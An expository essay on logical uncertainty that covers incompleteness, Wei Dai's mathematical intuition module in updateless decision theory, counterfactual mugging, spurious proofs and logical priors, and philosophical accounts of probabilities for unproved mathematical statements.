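# Mathematical intuition for an artificial reasoner: assigning probabilities to mathematics it cannot prove

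## Proof, truth and the kinds of statement that remain unproved

A mathematical intuition module is a component of an artificial agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical conclusions the agent has not proved. The term comes from Wei Dai, who in 2009 described a decision procedure that depends on such a component but did not specify how the component would work. People already have a rough version of this ability. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on a mathematics blog, Yuan (2016) asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Nobody can compute it in a reasonable time, but most people, if pressed, will give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. They do this even though the definition of π fixes the digit and, when Yuan wrote, mathematicians had not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in the long run.

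Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, rather than about the physical world. The kind of statement determines how much a probability can help and whether anything will ever show that the probability was a good one.

### Languages, axioms and proofs

A formal language is a fixed set of symbols with exact rules for which strings of them count as sentences. The language of arithmetic has a symbol for zero, one for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, variables that range over numbers, and the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if", "for every" and "there is". Axioms are sentences accepted without proof. Rules of inference allow steps from some sentences to others. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Refuting a sentence means proving its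 negation.

Two systems of axioms matter most. Peano arithmetic (PA) has seven simple axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus induction, by which every number has a property if zero has it and the next number after any number with the property has it too. PA has one induction axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a program can recognise every one of them. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is about sets, from which mathematicians can construct numbers, functions and nearly all other mathematical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes ZFC as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

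A machine can check any proof because it can recognise the axioms and the legitimate steps. A recent example is a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, developed it with the company's AI model Claude, wrote it in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and released it on November 20, 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Fields medallist James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands the argument (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

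Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A program can list every proof in PA one after another, and if a sentence is a theorem, its proof will eventually appear. If the sentence is not a theorem, the program may run forever, and no general method can determine in advance whether a sentence is a theorem. Anyone who has searched without success therefore has to estimate the odds that a proof exists by some other means.

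### Truth in a structure

Proof is a matter of symbols, but truth also depends on what the symbols are about. A structure, which logicians also call a model, is a domain of objects with relations among them, in which every sentence of the language is either true or false. For example, the sentence "there is a number which, added to itself, gives 1" is false in the whole numbers and true in the fractions. The standard natural numbers are the structure 0, 1, 2 and so on, and calling a sentence of arithmetic true, without further qualification, means that it holds in this structure.

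A sentence can be proved from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in every structure that satisfies them. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, it is true in some of these structures and false in others, and logicians call it independent of the axioms. Even PA is satisfied by unintended structures, called nonstandard models, which contain extra objects larger than every ordinary number.

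A system is consistent if nobody can derive both a sentence and its negation from it. Consistency is a weak requirement, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. Aaronson (2020), in *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, compares it to the belief that the moon is made of cheese, which could fit with all of someone's other beliefs about the moon and still be false. A system is sound if everything one can derive from it is true. Soundness depends on the subject matter, so inspecting the symbols alone cannot establish it.

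### The incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that there is no list of axioms from which every truth of arithmetic follows. His first incompleteness theorem, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936, is that any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements in its language that it neither proves nor refutes.

Gödel's second theorem says that no consistent system containing elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Gödel expressed consistency in arithmetic by assigning code numbers to sentences and proofs, so that a claim about proofs becomes a claim about numbers. For example, "ZFC is consistent" becomes "no number is the code of a ZFC proof that 0 = 1", which is a statement of arithmetic.

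Both results are easy to overstate. They show that some truths are unprovable in a particular system, not in an absolute sense, because anyone can add an unprovable statement as a new axiom and then prove it in one line. The enlarged system still has undecided statements of its own, and so does every further enlargement whose axioms a program can recognise. That condition is needed because, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, the set of all sentences true in the standard natural numbers is complete. It contains each sentence or its negation, but no program can list its members. The theorems also don't apply to every branch of mathematics. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication and the elementary theory of the real numbers are both complete, and a mechanical method can decide every question in either, given enough time.

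### Three kinds of unproved statement

One large class of unproved statements contains those that a computation or proof would settle, given enough time. A claim about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is an example. We know a method that is certain to find the digit, and the only obstacle is how long it would take. The class also includes theorems whose shortest proofs are too long for any person or machine to write down.

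For some statements of arithmetic, more time may not be enough, because the accepted axioms may not settle them. The standard example is the consistency of ZFC, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. The statement still has a definite answer, since a finite derivation of 0 = 1 either exists or does not. Aaronson illustrates this by adding to a system the axiom that the system is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, the new system is consistent if the original was. But it is unsound in either case, because if the original system is consistent, the new axiom is false, and if the original is inconsistent, every falsehood follows from it. So the system can be consistently extended with an axiom asserting either its consistency or its inconsistency, but only the first extension is sound.

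Statements about infinite sets can be more thoroughly open. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers (the points on a line) than whole numbers, although both collections are infinite. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set has a size strictly between the two. Gödel showed in 1940 that adding the hypothesis to ZFC creates no contradiction unless ZFC already contains one, and Paul Cohen showed the same for its negation in 1963. Their arguments give a step-by-step method for converting a ZFC proof of the hypothesis, or of its negation, into a proof that ZFC is inconsistent. Here neither extension of ZFC is obviously the unsound one. Aaronson describes the structures on both sides as at least somewhat plausible "sketches of mathematical reality", each with its defenders, and philosophers disagree about whether the hypothesis has a truth value at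 all.

Mathematicians often cannot tell which kind of unproved statement a famous conjecture is. For more than 160 years, nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis had a proof that was hard to find or could not be settled from the accepted axioms. Anyone who assigned it a probability before November 2026 did so without knowing which.

### What finite evidence can do

The form of an arithmetical statement determines how much a finite number of checks can reveal about it. A Π1 ("pi one") statement is a claim that every number passes some test that a program always finishes. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. To test 100, a program tries pairs of primes until it reaches 3 + 97.

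The Riemann hypothesis does not look like this at first, because it is about the points in the complex plane at which a certain function equals zero. But Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that it is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and H(n) for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis holds exactly when, for every n from 1 upwards,

σ(n) ≤ H(n) + exp(H(n)) · ln H(n).

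For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so 12 narrowly passes. The consistency of ZFC is also a Π1 statement. In this case, a number passes if it does not encode a ZFC proof of 0 = 1.

No number of successful checks proves a Π1 statement, but a single failure refutes it. If a Π1 statement is false, some particular number fails the test, and PA can verify that failure by calculation, so PA can refute every false Π1 statement. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would therefore also show that the conjecture is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this reasoning to explain why the unprovable sentence that Gödel constructed is true if the system is consistent. No comparable argument is available for the continuum hypothesis, whose independence does not settle whether it is true.

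A Π2 statement is a claim that for every number there is a second number such that the pair passes a mechanical test. The twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime, has this form. Finding that 101 and 103 are both prime confirms the claim for every n up to 100 but does not settle it for larger n. A long search above some n that finds no pair does not refute the conjecture, since the next pair may lie further on. Calculation alone can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, so settling it requires a general argument.

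P ≠ NP is also Π2. It is the conjecture that a computer cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the length of the input. It is enough to consider one such problem, which is to decide whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of true and false for its variables. The conjecture is then that for every program and every exponent k, there is a formula on which the program fails to give the right answer within k + nᵏ steps, where n is the formula's length. For any given program, exponent and formula, one can check this by running the program for that many steps and comparing its answer with the result of trying all the choices. A failure on one formula rules out only that program with that exponent, and infinitely many other pairs of program and exponent remain.

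These differences affect how a bet on a conjecture can be settled. A counterexample could settle a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, but only a proof could settle one on the twin prime conjecture.

### Logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the most common sort of mathematical doubt. Suppose that someone accepts the axioms of PA and wonders whether 8,051 is prime. Before trying any divisors, she can start from how common primes are. Yuan gives 1/ln N as a reasonable first guess for the probability that a large number N is prime, which is about 0.11 here. She then finds that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide 8,051. Only about 23 percent of all numbers pass those four tests, and every prime above 7 does, so her probability should rise to a little under one half. Later she finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and her probability drops to zero. Each change was sensible, but she made it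 by reasoning alone, without observing anything about the world or adopting a new axiom.

The usual rules of probability forbid every position she held except the last. They require that a certainty such as "0 = 0" have probability 1 and that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. PA proves that 8,051 is not prime, so for someone certain of PA, "8,051 is not prime" is equivalent to "0 = 0" and must have probability 1 from the beginning. The same conclusion follows if probability is pictured as weight spread over possible worlds. Evidence rules out worlds, but 83 × 97 is 8,051 in all of them, so she never had a world in which 8,051 was prime to which she could assign her 0.11.

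These rules assume logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) regard this assumption as central to classical Bayesian rationality, in which beliefs are probabilities that evidence revises by a fixed rule. *Embedded Agency*, their paper, surveys what is missing from theories of rational agents that are smaller than the world they reason about. They compare probability to a scale on which worlds are the weights, and logic to a tree that grows from its axioms without end. The scale works only if the tree is already complete, that is, if every consequence of the axioms has been derived.

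A reasoner with this kind of omniscience can still doubt some mathematical statements. If it were certain only of the ZFC axioms and their consequences, it would know the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π but could still give the continuum hypothesis a probability of one half, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it. It could also be uncertain whether ZFC is consistent, provided ZFC does not refute its own consistency. Standard probability theory can therefore represent doubt about independent statements, but not about the result of an unfinished calculation.

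The difficulty also arises in ordinary science. Bayesian reasoners adjust the probability of a hypothesis according to how likely it made what they observed, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone who cannot work out what a hypothesis implies does not know how large that adjustment should be. A physicist may have exactly the right equations for a turbulent fluid and still be unable to say whether new measurements are evidence for or against them.

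## The module in Wei Dai's decision theory

The idea of a mathematical intuition module began when Dai (2005), in *mathematical reasoning*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, asked how people come to believe some unproved conjectures and not others, and how an AI could do the same. He was replying to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had mentioned "impossible possible worlds", a line of work that tries to remove the assumption of logical omniscience from decision theory. Dai knew of this work but thought it had produced little beyond a formalism. A formalism can permit a probability of 0.99 for Goldbach's conjecture without explaining how to arrive at that number.

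Dai's own field, cryptography, depends heavily on such beliefs. Cryptographers could not prove that any cipher was hard to break, since a proof would have to establish at least that P ≠ NP. Many of the best methods for breaking ciphers also had no proof that they work, or had only a rough estimate of how long they take.

Two well-known designs for an ideal AI, Marcus Hutter's AIXI-tl and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, seem to avoid the problem because they rely on proof. Each starts with an initial policy, a hand-written program for making decisions, and changes it only after finding a proof that the change is an improvement. Dai argued that this leaves the machine stuck with the unproved beliefs built into its initial policy. Suppose that policy sends secrets using a certain cipher, on the assumption that the cipher is secure. The machine can't switch to a slower cipher until it proves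 that switching won't lower its expected utility. If the first cipher is weak but nobody can prove it, the machine will keep using it, no matter how much evidence of weakness there is.

Dai did not think it obvious that a powerful enough AI would be able to prove or refute every conjecture that mattered in practice. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had argued that many natural questions may be independent of the usual axioms, and that mathematicians should therefore work more like physicists. Dai thought that applied mathematicians largely did so already, but that nobody knew how to formalise what they were doing.

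### The algorithm

Four years later, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) described mathematical uncertainty as still an open problem. He proposed a decision procedure, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT), and assumed "for now" that the agent has a subroutine that supplies the beliefs it needs.

The agent is a program, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, its decision. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, so the choice of Y affects how that program runs. The choice also affects programs that instead call a differently written program whose output always matches that of S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program with S inside it. Since nobody knows which program that is, the designers give the agent a list of candidates P1, P2, ... and a utility function U. An execution history is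 the full record of what a program does when it runs, and U assigns a value to each combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, ...⟩, one for each program on the list.

When the input arrives, the agent considers each possible output Y in turn. The module produces a probability distribution P_Y over the combinations of histories, and the agent returns the Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, ...⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, ...⟩),

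where the sum runs over all the combinations. Dai described the use of expected utility as a temporary placeholder, to stand until someone works out how an agent should act under mathematical uncertainty.

The probabilities in P_Y represent only logical uncertainty, because each program on the list is fixed, and so is what it does. The weights that U gives to the programs represent uncertainty about which one is the real universe.

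In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister defines the module as a function M. Given an input X, an output Y and a sequence of histories E, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would have those histories if the agent returned Y on receiving X. The definition requires only that M is never negative and that, for each X and Y, its values add up to 1 across all E. An M that assigns probability 1 to an absurd sequence of histories meets both conditions, so the definition specifies the module's role in the algorithm but not how to build a good one. McAllister also leaves open how much of the programs' source code M can access.

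Dai soon found a fault in this version and replaced it with one he called UDT1.1. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the fault with two buttons. An agent presses red or green, has its memory of the choice erased, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that on the second occasion the module assigns a probability of 0.9 to the agent having pressed red first. Red is then worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and green only 0.1 × $10 = $1, so the agent presses red. If it reasons the same way on the first occasion, it gets $5 instead of $10.

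Under UDT1.1, the agent instead chooses a complete plan f, which specifies an output for every possible input, and then follows it. The module becomes M(f, E), the probability of the histories E if the agent carried out f. The agent compares the four possible plans for the buttons, finds that pressing green on both occasions gives the best outcome, and presses green. The module no longer has to estimate what the agent does on the other occasion, because f specifies it.

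### Counterfactual mugging with numbers

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. Omega, a being very good at predicting the agent, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

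Dai writes this as a short program that starts the agent with a balance of $100 and has one branch for each side of the coin. The heads branch calls S and subtracts $100 if S agrees to pay, so the final balance is $0 for an agent that pays and $100 for one that refuses. The agent can see this directly from the program. The tails branch calls Omega_Predict to find out what S would do on heads, and adds $10,000 if S would pay. The agent has to consult its module for this branch, because the code of Omega_Predict may be too complicated to follow to the end.

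Let q₁ be the module's probability that Omega_Predict returns "give $100" if S pays on heads, and q₀ the probability that it returns this if S refuses. The two sides of the coin have equal weight, and Dai takes utility to be the final balance, so the expected utilities are

paying: ½ · 0 + ½ · (100 + 10,000q₁) = 50 + 5,000q₁

refusing: ½ · 100 + ½ · (100 + 10,000q₀) = 100 + 5,000q₀.

Dai says only that q₁ must exceed q₀ by a large enough margin for paying to be better. With his numbers, the margin must be more than 0.01. If the module assigns probability 1 to Omega predicting perfectly, paying is worth $5,050 and refusing is worth $100. If the probability it assigns to each prediction is the same whatever S does, refusing is worth $50 more than paying.

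The theory is updateless in that the agent still gives the tails branch a weight of one half even though it knows the coin landed heads. An agent that revised its probabilities in the usual way would drop the tails branch on seeing heads and keep its $100.

### Outputs the agent will not choose

Whether Omega_Predict is accurate is the same general kind of question as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the module can answer it with a single probability. The numbers q₁ and q₀ are harder to interpret. S is a fixed program, so it either pays on heads or refuses, and the claim that it does the other is mathematically false. To compare the two options, the agent needs to know what would happen if this false claim were true, a question called a logical counterfactual.

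The standard way to calculate the probability of one claim supposing another is to divide the probability that both are true by the probability of the supposed claim. This works while the agent is unsure what it will do. Demski and colleagues point out that, for an agent that doesn't know the details of its own policy, "I do this" is neither a contradiction nor a triviality. But once the agent is certain that it will refuse, the claim that it pays has probability zero, and dividing by zero is impossible. The module therefore needs either some ignorance about the agent it belongs to or another way of handling false suppositions.

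A rival approach, often called ambient decision theory, drops the module and relies on proof. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) gave a precise version, building on an idea of Nesov's. The program world() calls the program agent() to get an action and returns a utility. The agent searches for proofs, in PA for example, of statements of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". It then takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility.

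This removes the unexplained component, but it also removes the probabilities. In Dai's mugging program, the agent would need a proof of what Omega_Predict returns for each choice. If the function takes too long to run and has no simpler description, the agent may find no proof, even when there is good reason to think the prediction is right. This is the problem Dai raised with AIXI-tl and the Gödel machine.

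The proofs themselves also pose a problem. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose that world() returns 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. If the agent takes action 2, then "if agent() = 1, then world() = 0" is true. An agent that found a proof of this sentence before any better proof would take action 2 because of it, which would make the sentence true.

Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that such spurious proofs could mislead the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts a proof from a separate search program, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. Löb's theorem explains why this check does not protect the agent from a malicious search program. The theorem says that if PA proves "if C is provable, then C is true", then PA also proves C.

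Let C be the claim that action 1 leads to 0 and action 2 leads to 5, and suppose the search program looks only for a proof of C. If C is provable, the program eventually finds a proof and gives it to the agent, which then takes action 2. The first half of C is then true because the agent does not take action 1, and the second half is true because of how world() works. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C. The agent therefore receives a valid proof of C, takes action 2, and gets only 5.

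Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies this failure in proof-searching agents that know too much about themselves. A natural repair is to trust short proofs over long ones, because spurious proofs tend to take many steps. Such a proof often simulates the agent, shows that it does not take the action, and then derives arbitrary consequences of taking it.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that proof length is not a reliable guide. In its example, action 1 gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 gives 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10. If PA is consistent, it has no such proof, because it could then also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The agent therefore takes action 2.

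The same reasoning yields a short proof in PA that action 1 leads to 0. If the agent took action 1, PA would have to contain the missing proof, and would then be inconsistent. But nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, and given that belief, the sensible answer to "what would action 1 have given?" is 10. A good module would have to answer 10 despite the short proof that action 1 leads to 0.

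### Probabilities from before the calculation

Updateless reasoning also requires the module to assign the probability a statement had before the agent worked out whether it was true. For example, suppose the millionth digit of π replaces Omega's coin. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and pays $10,000 if it is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even.

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev (2012) imagines an AI that cannot yet compute the digit and gives even and odd a probability of one half each. It has to write a successor that will face Omega with all the computing power it needs. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked. Choosing a successor that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The bet is worth $4,950 on average, so the AI should write a successor that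 pays.

But when the successor pays, it may already have a proof that the digit is even, and would then be handing over money for the sake of a case it knows is as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. If an agent should always do what it would have wanted to commit itself to, it has to keep using its original probability of one half for such decisions forever. Slepnev calls such a fixed set of starting probabilities a "logical prior". He found the conclusion startling and asked whether there was a way to avoid it.

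One commenter replied that the problem may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after checking the digit and finding it even, and no correct check could have that result.

Slepnev was responding to a puzzle with much higher stakes. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai (2012) imagines an agent that wants only paperclips and a rival that wants only staples. The millionth digit is odd, so Omega has given the first agent a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, the rival would have received one that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before either knew the digit, both would have gained by agreeing that whoever received a universe would give the other control of it, since each would have exchanged a one-half chance of 10¹⁰ for a one-half chance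 of 10²⁰. The rival now asks the first agent to honour the deal they would have made.

Nesov answered that the agent should keep the universe. He argued that an agent that sees how a coin landed learns which of several possible worlds it is in, and the others still count. But if it learns a digit of π, it finds out that some of the worlds it had considered were never possible, so they are worth nothing. Dai replied that if the agent could rewrite itself before it knew the digit, it would choose to become an agent that gives the universe away. Nesov changed his mind more than once and finally said that he no longer knew the correct decision, and Dai said that he was in a similar position.

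The opposite view also has a difficulty, which Dai raised himself. If an agent should act as if it did not know the millionth digit, it is hard to say why it shouldn't also ignore the first digit, or the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. In his more practical version, two people building an AI together could agree now on how much weight each person's goals will have, or they could leave the bargaining to the AI, which will know far more about what each goal would take to achieve.

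Participants in a September 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, worked on the problem. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Slepnev, 2013) describes the aim as an agent that pays Omega but calculates the digit first when someone offers it an ordinary bet. The agent's logical prior would have to give weight to inconsistent theories, such as PA plus the wrong parity for a digit.

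The participants first tried to build such theories one axiom at a time, adding either a sentence or its negation and rejecting only contradictions with short proofs. They got stuck because both choices can lead to a short contradiction. They then tried scoring complete theories by how many consistency checks they pass, and defining counterfactuals by the theories that scored best. Under this definition, the supposition that PA holds implied both that PA is consistent and that it is inconsistent.

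The version Slepnev reports as successful draws random proofs from a weighted collection of theories. The probability that an action yields a particular utility is the share of valid proofs about that action's utility that arrive at that value. Slepnev has the agent choose a program to run rather than an answer to give, so that it calculates before taking an ordinary bet. The program can then compute the digit and bet accordingly. But the construction needs a suitable weighting of the theories, and the workshop participants did not say where that should come from.

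Work from 2025 suggests that the starting probabilities are a more basic obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport consider agents whose beliefs come from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. They call such an agent's prior "terrible". The agent's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet had time to reason, and if it kept relying on them, it would be basing its decisions on arbitrary numbers.

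They look for a solution in a variant of counterfactual mugging with stakes of $10 and $100 and a coin of unknown bias. The agent first sees some practice tosses. In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, so the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In another version, Omega averages over every set of practice tosses the agent might have seen, so the agent should ignore the tosses and treat the coin as fair.

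Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way, using what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to. They don't yet know how to do this. A practice toss is a definite observation, but it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent thinks for longer. They propose using the agent's complete list of beliefs, but a sentence that lists all its current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it has assigned a probability. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat extended logical induction to cover such long sentences, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would make a reasonable updateless agent possible.

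Their proofs about agents without this difficulty also rely heavily on the module. They want to show that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself, and one of their theorems assumes that the agent can judge the value of its best future action before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

### Preferences over all of mathematics

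The programs P1, P2, ... were a simplification. Dai allowed from the start that the universe might be a mathematical object that no program can compute, and his last example removes the restriction to programs. It uses the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent that took this seriously would need preferences over all mathematical structures. Dai suggests representing them by a utility function, or a ranking, over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory. The agent would then "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason or form intuitions about.

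Dai proposed this as the default setting for a general decision theory because nobody can rule out that Tegmark is right. Even if he is wrong, people may care directly about some mathematical structures, whether or not they exist physically.

With this change, the module has to assign probabilities to many more sentences, including the continuum hypothesis and others about sets that no calculation can settle. Whether a probability for that hypothesis could ever change a decision is a separate question. Dai acknowledged that his proposal needs a solution to logical uncertainty in every mathematical domain and a way to translate vague human preferences into exact preferences over structures.

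It is also unclear whether an agent should have preferences about sentences. One respondent to Slepnev's post called a prior over statements a "type error", arguing that statements only describe structures and that an agent should care about the structures themselves. The distinction matters for independent statements, which are true in some structures and false in others. If a module gives such a statement a probability of one half, its designer needs to explain what that is the probability of.

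## What a probability of a mathematical statement means

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described an awkward consequence of the theory of personal probability, which treats probabilities as a rational person's degrees of belief. To comply fully with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π must first compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage accepted that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) take up his challenge in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*.

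A mathematical intuition module is in the same position as Savage's bettor. If 0 and 1 are the only rational probabilities for a claim about a digit of π, a module that has not computed the digit has no sensible probability to output.

### The argument for 0 or 1

The usual argument relies on a betting game that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti devised. A bookie names a price for each statement, and a gambler then chooses what to buy or sell at those prices. The argument has four premises:

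1. The price premise: a person's probability for a statement is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true.
2. The sure-loss premise: her prices are irrational if a gambler could choose bets that cost her money in every possible world. Prices either have this fault or lack it, with no degrees in between.
3. The worlds premise: the possible worlds are the logically possible ones, and π has the same digits in all of them.
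4. The total-evidence premise: she must use everything she knows, including what π is.

The sixth decimal digit of π is 2. Suppose that a bookie who doesn't know this offers to buy or sell tickets on each of the ten possible digits at 10 cents each, where the ticket on the correct digit pays $1. A gambler buys the ticket on 2 and makes 90 cents. He also sells the bookie the other nine tickets for another 90 cents, and none of them pays. The bookie loses $1.80 in every possible world. She could have avoided this only by pricing the ticket on 2 at $1 and the others at zero.

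The gambler has to know the digit to choose these bets, but de Finetti's definition depends only on whether such bets exist, not on whether anyone could find them.

### Worlds that nobody has ruled out

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking rejected the worlds premise and replaced logically possible worlds with personally possible ones. These are the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out by observation, calculation or any other kind of thinking. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, defends the change by arguing that being rational means doing as well as you can from your own limited perspective, so a loss that only a better-informed person could foresee does not make you irrational.

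Someone who has not computed the sixth digit has ten personally possible worlds to consider, one for each value the digit could have. If she prices a bet on each value at 10 cents, she is not guaranteed a loss across those worlds. When she computes the digit, nine of the worlds drop out and her price for 2 rises to $1. It was not irrational for her to bet before computing it.

The mathematics of betting still works with impossible worlds on the list. De Finetti proved that a set of prices avoids a sure loss exactly when it is a weighted average of the worlds. For a finite list of worlds, this means that the price of each statement X is

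c(X) = Σ λ_w · v_w(X),

where v_w(X) is 1 if X is true in world w and 0 if it is false, and the weights λ_w are never negative and add up to 1. If the list contains only the logically possible worlds, this condition gives the ordinary rules of probability. A longer list gives weaker rules.

Pettigrew illustrates this with three sentences, A, B and C, where C means "A or B". Someone who has not noticed the connection has eight worlds to consider, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false. Any three probabilities are rational for her, even 0.6 for A and 0.3 for C. Once she notices what C means, she can rule out four of these worlds. The probability of C must then be at least as high as that of A and that of B, and no higher than their sum. If she also learns that A and B can't both be true, the probability of C must equal the sum.

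One worry is that this approach rules out nothing, because any proposition might be personally possible for someone. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices. Pettigrew replies that each person is bound by what they have already worked out. For example, he has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so it would be irrational for him to doubt it.

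This is a good answer to the charge that Hacking's rules are empty, but it doesn't help much in designing a module, because the rules permit doubt about the digit without favouring reasonable probabilities over unreasonable ones. Before the calculation, a price of 91 cents on 7 and 1 cent on each other digit is as coherent as 10 cents on each.

Pettigrew also addresses the time and effort that thinking takes. He uses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good about the value of information to determine when a person deserves criticism for not having worked something out. He still requires logical omniscience of ideal agents, which have no limits on computation or memory.

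### Entailment as something to learn

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber sought a smaller change to the worlds premise in response to a problem Clark Glymour had raised about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1. Updating one's beliefs on something already certain changes nothing, so the anomaly apparently could not have supported the theory.

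Garber argued that Einstein had learned a logical fact, namely that his theory H entailed the old observation E. A logically omniscient scientist would have known this as soon as he thought of H. Assuming logical omniscience therefore also prevents Bayesian theory from describing how people learn from observations. Garber thought it absurd to treat logical ignorance as a worse failing than factual ignorance. In his view, not knowing the least prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

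His solution treats "H entails E" as a sentence with no internal structure and assigns it a probability. The possible worlds must then follow the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but they can include false claims about what entails what. One further rule excludes worlds in which H and "H entails E" are true but E is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that E is certain and Einstein initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to H being true and entailing E, 0.2 to H being true and not entailing E, 0.1 to H being false and entailing E, and 0.5 to H being false and not entailing E. The probability of H is then 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. When he learns that H entails E, only the first and third possibilities remain, and the probability of H rises to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

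Garber considered an alternative that he called the evolving probability model. When a reasoner discovers that H entails E, she sets the probability of E given H to 1 and then makes the rest of her beliefs as coherent as she can. Coherence becomes a goal for the end of inquiry instead of a requirement at every moment. Garber rejected this model partly because it gives too little guidance, since a reasoner who follows it could either raise or lower her confidence in H.

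Garber's own solution still requires too much logical knowledge. Pettigrew describes a student meeting Peirce's law, "if ((if p then q) implies p), then p", for the first time. The law depends only on how "if" works, so Garber's reasoner must be certain of it. But a student who becomes more confident with each row of the truth table is behaving sensibly. Seidenfeld and colleagues object more generally that people's actual ignorance need not match any such weakened set of rules. They add that none of these proposals includes an account of how to make decisions. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that approaches like Garber's cannot solve the problem of old evidence at all.

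### Withheld information and degrees of incoherence

I. J. Good suggested a way around the total-evidence premise. His statistician has an assistant, the "stooge", who sees all the data but reports only what she has told him to. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply this to a statistician who knows that π begins 3.14159 and wants the next digit. The stooge draws a circle of radius √2 and a square inside it with corners at (±1, ±1). The square has area 4 and the circle 2π, so a random point in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π.

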